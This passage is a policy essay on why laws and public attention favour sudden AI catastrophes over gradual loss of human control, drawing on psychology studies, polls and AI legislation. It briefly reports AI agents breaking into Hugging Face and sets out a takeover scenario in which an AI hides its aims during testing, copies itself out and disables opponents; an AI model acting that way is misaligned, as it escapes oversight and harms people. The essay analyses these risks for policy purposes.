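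- On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".
- On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", which Altman declined to attend.
- On 16 November the state of California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

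Unlike a slow catastrophe, the break-in happened at a particular time, and both the victim and the owner of the agents were named companies. A proposed remedy was also ready. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Yuqing Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley asked at the hearing why AI developers should not simply pay for the damage they cause, under what he called a standard doctrine of American law.

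Over the same months, Claude led a fast-growing share of Anthropic's research and development. This arguably matters more for the slow scenarios than the break-in does, but it injured nobody and broke no obvious law, so a prosecutor had no case to bring. Some members of Congress did respond to such trends with a draft bill that would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But Congress can delay the bill indefinitely, whereas Hawley gave OpenAI a deadline of about three weeks.

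Another trend drew an official response without any break-in. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese AI models, and warned that removing these models later would take years, according to *The Record*. This is the kind of lock-in that governments would have to take seriously to address slow-onset scenarios. The trend had no clear date and few identifiable victims, but officials could blame a foreign rival, which may matter more than a sudden start.

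The comparison cannot prove that suddenness caused the stronger response. The break-in was also an apparent crime, and politicians might have reacted just as strongly to a crime that unfolded slowly. A few months is too short for a fair comparison, since responses to a trend are likely to take longer. Starting with a famous incident also leaves out the incidents that nobody followed up. If the slow changes of 2026 turn out to be harmless, officials were right to spend their time on the break-in. A better test would be to list incidents and trends in advance, have experts rate how dangerous each one is, and then count the official responses over several years.

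An event can also draw attention to dangers beyond itself. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that Senator Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. But an attack on a company by AI agents is a case of active loss of control, and the natural remedies are stronger containment, better tests and liability for damage. All three could succeed while people kept handing decisions to well-behaved systems.

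### The children who used Character.AI

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI companions, complicates the idea that governments overlook slow harms. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over months of private conversation and has no obvious date. For years, mainly researchers worried about it. Then in October 2024 Megan Garcia, from Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, and other families followed. In September 2025 Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, and that autumn the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

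By October 2026 Character.AI was bankrupt. When it tried to sell its assets, 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, *TechSpot* reported. In December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. It said the service would continue and the sale would exclude the accounts of under-18s.

A diffuse harm can gain attention when people can connect it to a named person, as AIDS did after Rock Hudson's death. The lawsuits turned a trend into a series of events, each with a date, a victim and a defendant. The timing fits this explanation but does not rule out others, such as the rapid growth in the number of teenagers using chatbots.

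The names also shaped the response, which concentrated on children and their data. Adults can still use the service as much as they like, though Kulveit and colleagues would track adults' relationships with AI, among other things. There are good reasons to protect children first, but a government that stopped there would have treated only what Boin and colleagues call a symptom.

Gradual disempowerment might one day produce a victim of this kind. A farmer could lose the farm because of an automated decision that every official agrees is wrong but none can reverse. Journalists and courts would know how to handle such a case, and the farmer would probably get compensation and perhaps a correction to the software. But people might not ask why the ministry could not overrule its own system unless somebody had a proposal ready.

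## How people judge slow change and sudden danger

Politicians may neglect slow dangers because voters don't notice them. Researchers have found that people get used to gradual change and overrate dangers that make a good story. Both findings suggest that people would worry more about a sudden AI takeover than a slow catastrophe. But in surveys, people often worry at least as much about losing their jobs to AI, a slow change, as about a sudden takeover.

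### Shifting baselines

People judge what is normal mainly by what they remember from recent years, so when conditions change slowly, their standard of comparison changes too. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so underestimated the total decline.

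*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly this happens with weather. The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted those about the weather. They compared each county's temperature in each week with its average for that week in 1981–1990. Some places had warmed or cooled much more than others since then, so the researchers could check whether people commented less on unusual temperatures after several years of them.

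Moore and colleagues found that an unusually cold week prompted more posts about the weather, but after about five years of such cold it no longer did. People seemed to get used to unusual heat even faster, although that estimate is less precise. The researchers concluded that people's idea of normal weather comes from what they experienced between two and eight years earlier. If people keep adjusting this way, about a quarter of the years in a high-emissions century would seem cooler than normal to Americans, even as the country became much hotter.

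People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, so people had apparently stopped remarking on something that still bothered them.

People's posts are only a rough guide to what they notice. The study covered average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

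They call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the story that a frog in slowly heated water will stay there until it dies. They also call the story apocryphal, and it is false. A healthy frog will get out if it can when the water becomes uncomfortably warm.

### A tax office with a moving baseline

A moving baseline can hide a very large change if the change is steady. Suppose a tax office hands another 3% of all its decisions to an AI system each year, and its staff compare the present with the average of two to eight years ago. That average is the level of five years ago, so the increase always looks like 15 percentage points. When the system makes 90% of the decisions, 75% seems normal to the staff, and the increase looks no larger than it did when the system made 30%.

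If the office instead went from 0% to 90% in three years, at 30 points a year, the staff's idea of normal would be only about 4%, and the change would look enormous. Shifting baselines could therefore help explain how people miss a loss of control that takes decades, but they are a much weaker explanation for missing one that takes three years.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people get used to delegating decisions. They could adjust faster than they do to changes in weather, because a helpful AI system causes no discomfort that would make them notice the change.

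### The lake that stopped freezing

The way a trend is presented can make it easier to notice. As an undergraduate at Princeton, Grace Liu learned that the local lake had not frozen for several winters and that long-term residents missed skating on it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Jake Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether either-or facts, such as whether a lake froze, affect people more than gradual ones.

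In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, participants read about a fictional town and saw one of two graphs. One showed the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other showed whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two graphs. Participants then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

In experiments with 799 people, the lake graph, which showed either-or data, led to higher ratings than the temperature graph. The difference was a moderate 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than one who saw the temperature graph about 61% of the time. For the fictional town, the average rating was 7.5 with the lake graph and 6.6 with the temperature graph, according to SciComm Bites'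 *Graphs that make the frog jump*. In a version with real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested a reason. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73% thought the pattern had shifted noticeably at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. The underlying trend was gradual in both cases, so the researchers call the sudden shift an "illusion".

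A government could report delegation to AI in a similar way. It could publish whether each benefits office passed a yearly test of handling a week's claims without its AI system, rather than the share of claims the system handles. A record of five passes followed by three failures would probably attract more attention than a rising curve. But readers might blame the first failure on whatever else happened that year. The participants in the lake experiments also presumably knew that climate change was harmful, whereas many people would see nothing wrong with an office that cannot work without its software. Liu and her co-authors did not test whether noticing a change leads people to act, which they leave to future work.

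### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing while making it less likely. A flood caused by an earthquake cannot be more likely than a flood from any cause, because the second category includes the first. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge the more specific event to be more likely.

In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of events that might happen the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly, and their average was 3.1%.

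Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a congress in Istanbul that year, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the outcome would be if the cause happened, and don't allow enough for the chance that the cause won't happen.

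The table gives two AI stories of five steps each. In both, every step has a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The numbers are invented.

| Step | A sudden takeover | A slow catastrophe | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company builds an AI system far more capable than people | Firms and ministries hand most decisions to AI systems | 70% |
| 2 | The system has aims its developers did not intend | Institutions no longer need most people's work or taxes | 49% |
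| 3 | It hides those aims during testing | Elections stop affecting what institutions do | 34% |
| 4 | It copies itself to computers outside the company | People try to reverse the change and fail | 24% |
| 5 | It disables its opponents before they can react | The loss of control becomes permanent | 17% |

Someone who finds every step likely may conclude that the whole story is likely, but its probability is only about one in six. The slow story has the same weakness as the takeover story.

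This calculation covers only one path to catastrophe, and there could be others. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai argued that no single story is likely to cover most of the risk from AI, and worried that a vivid one would stick in readers' minds as the main thing to fear. If there were ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 26%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that relying on scenarios leads people to underestimate the chance of outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways.

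Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make a danger look too small. Anyone who split the takeover story into ten steps and again guessed 70% for each would get about 3%, although the danger would be no smaller. Smaller steps should usually get higher probabilities.

### Stories with a motive

AI takeover stories may get more attention than slow ones because a takeover has a culprit with a motive. This explanation is likelier than detail alone, because a slow story can be just as detailed. Critch's production web, for example, has at least as many steps as most takeover stories.

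Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank the likelihood of several possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction. In one version of the list, one finding was that he had killed an employee, and 23% of students ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. In the other version, he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked this above drug addiction. The motive made the killing seem more plausible, although it excluded killings for any other reason.

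An AI system that kills people to stop them from switching it off has a motive of this kind, but an economy that gradually stops needing workers doesn't. No experiment has shown that this difference affects how people judge AI risks, but the idea fits a remark in the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. A humanities scholar told the interviewers that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about, which doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

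Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce this error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, 25% did. Forecasters might make this error less often with AI scenarios if they asked in how many of 100 possible futures each one happens.

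### A misreading of Christiano's story

Readers of a slow scenario may also misjudge how it ends. Christiano's post begins with bad proxy measures and people gradually losing control, but AI systems can eventually take over by force. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in a summary for Vox that the post's first scenario envisions "human irrelevance", not precisely extinction. He described the second as one where society breaks down and persuasive machines keep giving advice that some people follow.

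Carl Shulman complained in the comments that Christiano's wording "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize control. Matthews had also taken "influence" to mean the ability to win people over, as a start-up founder influences investors, whereas Christiano had meant it to include control of the military. Christiano agreed that the article was wrong about this and that his choice of word had probably caused the mistake. He also conceded a miscommunication about how the story ends.

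Still, he thought readers who focused on robot armies would underestimate how hard the alignment problem is, so he did not emphasise the armies. Shulman replied that readers need to understand both how the world gets onto a bad path and where the path leads.

One article is weak evidence about readers in general, especially since Christiano's own wording contributed to the mistake. But the mistake matters because people who think a slow catastrophe ends in irrelevance will probably rank it below a danger that ends in death.

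In an October 2026 article, Landymore illustrated gradual disempowerment with people who got stranded on a dangerous mountain after an AI system planned their hike. The example is easy to picture, but it doesn't show people losing the power to change course, as they would in a slow catastrophe, because the hikers can plan their next trip themselves.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

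Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. If they are right, such talk could also distract people from the early stages of a slow catastrophe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

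The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment.

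In the third experiment, participants in every group considered present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equal in impact.

Hoes and Gilardi measured individual opinions. A government's attention could still shift even if voters' opinions did not, because a minister with one AI bill to pass has to choose which risks to address, while a survey respondent can worry about several at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how extinction stories affect funding and regulators' attention.

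### What people fear about AI

By the autumn of 2026, many Americans were worried about both present harms and catastrophe. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many wanted the government to protect workers. The question about human control doesn't distinguish fear of rogue machines from fear of government agencies that can't overrule their own software.

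Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, though respondents were much more worried about other people using AI to do harm. Job replacement was still the main fear in research that TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* covered in August.

A lack of public concern therefore cannot fully explain why governments neglect slow AI dangers. Job loss from AI develops gradually, and it already worries people at least as much as an AI takeover does. If governments simply followed public fears, job loss would be near the top of their agenda.

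But people who fear losing a job may not fear losing influence, and few of these polls measure what people would give up to keep their influence. Someone who wants humans to control AI might still choose the hospital with the shortest queue, even if an AI system runs it and nobody there can overrule the system.

Workers may fear for jobs in general without fearing for their own. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave survey participants arrival dates for transformative AI ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

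Some experts worry about slow harms too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, and the centralisation of power came second, with 24%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, although specialists ranked it only twentieth for severity. The five-year horizon would leave out much of the harm from a catastrophe that took decades.

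### Messages that move people

Campaigners have tested which arguments work best. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tried messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Anyone who wants to warn about a slow catastrophe can therefore start with a harm that people already care about. But gradual disempowerment is an existential risk too, and a campaign about jobs might never get as far as the loss of control.

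One possible answer is to link the two. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most compelling case for safety rules started with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to the break-in at Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. But focus groups are small, and even this message relied on a sudden event to connect the present to the future.

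No published experiment seems to have directly compared reactions to slow and sudden AI catastrophes. Researchers could describe the same outcome, such as people permanently losing control of their governments, to two groups. One group would read that it took a week and the other that it took twenty years. Both would then rate how likely and how bad it was, and say how much tax they would pay to prevent it. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether people discount a catastrophe because it is slow or because they doubt that any AI catastrophe will happen.

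## Laws written around single incidents

Even if voters worry about slow dangers, regulators can act only on dangers the law covers. The main American laws on advanced AI define a catastrophe as a single incident. European law is broader, and also regulates some of the everyday delegation to AI through which people could gradually lose control.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that meets three conditions:

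1. The developer's model would "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
2. The harm would arise "from a single incident".
3. In that incident, the model would do one of three things. It would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it would evade the control of its developer or user. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it would carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

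Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Most of these incidents involve death or injury, but developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such reports could give early warning of the joint defection that Christiano describes.

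The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and fines large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

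MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a broader draft of SB 53, which covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and set a threshold of 100 people. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 but dropped "scheme, or course of conduct". Under the draft, a lawyer could have argued that ten years of automated decisions were a course of conduct. It would be much harder to argue that they were a single incident, especially since the legislature removed the broader wording.

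### Ten years without an incident

Suppose that over ten years a country's banks, courts and benefit offices hand their decisions to AI systems that use models from four firms. Every model works as designed, but the systems still make some mistakes, as people do. Each year, wrong decisions contribute to 12 deaths among people who lose their homes or benefits, and destroy $300 million of property. By year ten, no office can work without its system. A new government wants to judge benefit claims differently, but nobody in the ministry knows how to change the process.

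The total damage passes $1 billion in the fourth year, and the deaths pass 50 in the fifth. This does not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 or RAISE, because the harm does not come from a single incident. Without the single-incident requirement, the case would still fail the third condition, because none of the models has helped with a weapon, evaded anyone's control or committed a crime.

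If the legislature deleted that condition too, it would still have to decide whether to count each firm's harm separately. Over ten years, each firm's models contribute to 30 deaths and $750 million of damage, so every firm stays below both thresholds if counted alone. Causation could also be disputed. If human officials used to make more mistakes than the systems do, the systems have saved lives overall. RAISE also expressly lets a large developer argue that another person or factor may be responsible, and the developer could easily blame the ministry that chose the system.

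Both laws also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, so they would leave out the work of federal courts and benefit offices even if the rest of the definition were wider.

The most important loss in this example is the government's ability to change course. This is neither an injury nor damage to property, so a law based on deaths, injuries and property damage could leave it out.

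The laws would also miss some sudden disasters. Suppose a fault in a shared model stops benefit payments in year nine, and 60 people die within a week. This is a single incident with enough deaths to meet the threshold, but the laws would probably not treat the danger as catastrophic, because an ordinary malfunction isn't one of the kinds of model behavior they list. The final shock in Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk therefore meets the definition only if it is of a listed kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack by an AI system.

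### Europe's wider definition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and their developers must assess and reduce the risks. The definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from one incident.

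In the test case, each developer could reasonably examine how its model might affect people's rights in court. But the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of particular models, and each developer assesses its own. If a country comes to depend on four firms' models together, none of the firms has clearly failed to do its job, so the main obstacle is the lack of a responsible party.

The European Commission's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks, which could include slow ones. But the code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. In the test case, officials could shut down any of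 the models but couldn't do the work themselves afterwards.

### What the companies test for

AI companies also set their own capability thresholds, which are abilities that require stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included thresholds for helping with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and includes checks for models that might undermine human control.

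OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. One of several criteria a danger must meet to be tracked is that its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which a slow catastrophe could meet if it were irreversible. But OpenAI must also be able to measure the danger, and nobody yet has a good measure of a society's loss of control.

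The thresholds for AI research come closest to covering the slow scenarios, because they concern how much of a company's own work AI could do without people. Testing a model against the other thresholds would reveal little in the test case, because a benefits office could use the same model for 5% of its decisions in year one and 90% in year ten, and an evaluator would get the same results both times.

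| Rule | What it requires in the test case | Where it stops | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Developers publish safety plans and the intended uses of their models | There is no single incident and no listed conduct | Threshold, followed by causation |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Each developer assesses serious risks from its own model | Dependence comes from several firms' models and the offices' choices | No responsible party |
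| Company frameworks | Each firm tests its models for dangerous abilities | Delegation grows without any new ability | Threshold |

### Three bills in Congress

In December 2026 Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

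**The FRONTIER Act** began as a bipartisan bill in July. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office shows that the original version used nearly the same definition as California, including the single-incident requirement. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model only if a catastrophic risk was "present or impending". Even a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. In the test case, it is hard to identify a 90-day period in which the danger would be impending. Trahan's later version has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

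The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would be a powerful check on a model that is dangerous from the start. But the four firms' models would have a good chance of passing, because each works as designed and the danger comes from how much the country relies on them.

**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the only one of the three that clearly addresses part of the slow-onset risk. It would let the government act before anyone is hurt, by setting "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and requiring AI companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

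But these powers would apply to AI companies, and the draft would not stop a benefits office from losing its last human assessors. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, but in the test case the models do what their developers intended. Most measures would take effect after 18 months. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but they are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

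Other federal proposals define the danger similarly. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, largely followed the states' definition of catastrophic risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Anthropic circulated a draft in Congress that would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

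An older bill, which has not become law, came closer to including slow harm. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines an "adverse AI incident" to include "a significant erosion of civil liberties". Erosion is usually gradual, so an official would have to decide when it had become an incident.

### Why legislators might want narrow definitions

Narrow definitions are easier to enforce. A prosecutor can count deaths and estimate damage, and a developer can work out in advance what the law requires. A ban on "gradually disempowering people" would give neither of them much guidance. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises the same problem about proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that makes them better. Lorica asks whether such a pause would cover a coding agent that improves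 a training pipeline, and doubts that a ban without a clear definition would prohibit anything specific.

Laws written around single incidents also limit what officials can do. A government that could halt any AI system it considered harmful to society might use that power against systems its opponents used. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order, and a developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify it. People worried about gradual disempowerment have reason to take the risk of abuse seriously, since Kulveit and colleagues warn that some remedies would give the state too much power.

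Supporters can also argue that a law about frontier models is meant to address only one problem. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, but left them free to regulate how organisations, including state agencies, use AI. Its co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised its "targeted approach" of focusing on the few largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A legislature could pass one law for catastrophic incidents and another for dependence, but this only helps if it does pass the second law.

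The political argument is harder to test. California's Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and the governor signed it. The year before, he had vetoed SB 1047, which had also passed the legislature and also concentrated on very large harms. SB 1047 demanded much more of developers, including the ability to shut their models down, so the lighter duties in SB 53 may have mattered more than its definition of harm.

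Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough, even for the dangers that SB 53 covers. Widening the law's definition to include slow loss of control would therefore achieve little by itself, because the main result would be another section in each developer's safety plan.

### Keeping a person in the decision

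European law already regulates the kind of decision in the test case. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right not to face significant decisions made solely by automated means. There are exceptions. A bank, for instance, might rely on the one for decisions that a contract requires, and a benefits office on the one for decisions that national law authorises, but both would still need safeguards.

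The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an office could have someone approve whatever the system recommends. European regulators have said that such token approval does not count as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's highest court closed part of the loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even when the lender formally makes the final decision.

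The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, which include many systems for assessing credit, deciding on public benefits and helping judges apply the law. People who oversee these systems must be able to understand their limits, override them and stop them. The organisations using them must assign this job to people with suitable training and authority. Unlike SB 53, these rules make the bank or office responsible for how it uses AI, without requiring anyone to prove that a catastrophe would follow. The duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work.

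Evidence about human oversight in general is discouraging. Ben Green reviewed dozens of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also warned that such policies can make a faulty system look legitimate. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals making hiring and lending decisions were about as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one. These results concern errors and bias in individual decisions, so they don't show whether an institution could stop using AI altogether.

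Courts have sometimes done better than individual reviewers. Job-centre staff in Poland rarely overruled the system that sorted unemployed people, but in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal found fault with its legal basis, and the government abolished it the following year. This was fairly easy because the system was simple and only a few years old, and the job centres still had staff who knew the work.

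Individual rights also give limited protection to an institution's skills. Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year and each officer can make 500, so it needs 200 officers. If an AI system takes over the decisions and 1% of applicants ask for a human review, two officers can handle every request. If the office keeps only those two, it has lost 99% of its capacity to work without the system. The rules on high-risk uses have a similar gap, because they apply to each system separately and do not limit how many decisions a country delegates to AI in total.

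### Acting before an incident

A law could instead require action when an indicator crosses a set level. American AI laws already use similar thresholds to decide whom to regulate. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not the model has harmed anyone. Legislators could also set a threshold for dependence on AI.

SB 53 contains some criteria for a good threshold. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. It must consider whether companies can tell early on that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law has a broader reporting requirement. From 2028, its oversight office must report annually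 on anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with any recommended changes to the law.

The share of decisions an office delegates to AI would be a poor measure by these criteria. An office could lower its figure by having a clerk sign every recommendation, and an outside inspector would struggle to tell whether the clerk had really made the decision. A yearly drill in which the office works without the AI system, like the benefits-office test suggested earlier, would be easier to verify.

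A law might require any office that failed two drills in a row to train more staff, and forbid it to delegate further decisions to AI until it passed. This would make the office responsible for staying able to work without AI. Nobody would have to show that a particular model had caused harm, or add up the effects of four firms' products.

In the earlier example of a tax office that stops recruiting, a rule that applied once fewer than 60 of its 100 inspectors remained would take effect in the fifth year, while the office still had enough experienced people to train recruits. A rule triggered only by 50 deaths in a single incident might never take effect.

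Such a rule would also have problems. Managers could schedule the drill for a quiet week or train staff only in the simplest claims, which is another case of Christiano's problem with proxy measures. Some offices would pay for skills they never needed. A bank might move its work to a country without the rule, as firms do in Critch's story. And an office could pass every drill while its minister ignored the voters, so the rule would preserve only one of the things people need to change course.

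Legislators would also have to decide how much discretion to leave to officials. An automatic rule is harder to abuse but could respond to a false alarm, while a rule that officials can waive may never be used. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, bank regulators agreed on a capital buffer that they could raise when lending grew unusually fast, with a published indicator as a guide. National authorities made the final decision, and the United States kept its buffer at zero for years after introducing it.

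## What early action costs, and which slow dangers have been dealt with

A rule that keeps an office able to work without AI costs money from its first year, and if it succeeds, there is no visible result. The minister who has to approve the rule can see the benefits of delegating more work to AI, such as shorter queues and a smaller wage bill. The possible harm is years away and depends on thousands of other offices also delegating. A minister who refused would give up all the benefits to the office but reduce the danger only very slightly.

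Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of a new technology tend to be expected, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and shared. By the time regulators respond, the technology has defenders who depend on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. At first, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify restricting it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his conclusion that by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

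The tax office that stops recruiting inspectors faces this dilemma. While its AI contract is new, the office can cancel it cheaply but has no evidence that it should. By the time it has the evidence, most of its inspectors will have left.

Parson compared the dilemma with about forty years of managing environmental and safety risks, and found that regulators often overcame it. A new engine may be unfamiliar, but its exhaust contains known pollutants, so regulators can tell early what to limit. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run them, and engineers can add several layers of protection without knowing exactly how a failure would start.

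Regulators did worse when the harm depended on how people used a technology, or when the technology was too vaguely defined to regulate as one thing. Parson lists AI among the vaguely defined technologies. This seems right for delegation to AI, which happens across banks and ministries, but less so for the development of the most advanced models, which a few companies do in large data centres. That may be another reason laws concentrate on developers.

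Parson warns that in these successes regulators usually let the harm grow and then caught up, as they did with car exhausts, and that this works only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving". It would not work for a danger that became irreversible before regulators caught up.

Collingridge advised making mistakes easier to correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. A government following this advice might buy from several AI suppliers and keep some offices that still work by hand.

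### When waiting is the better choice

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and would cost 1,000 if it is. The government can remove it now for 50. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real, but there is a chance *q* that it will then be too late to remove it. Otherwise, removing it will still cost 50.

Nine times out of ten, the danger turns out not to exist and waiting costs nothing. Otherwise the government pays either 50 or 1,000, so the average cost of waiting is

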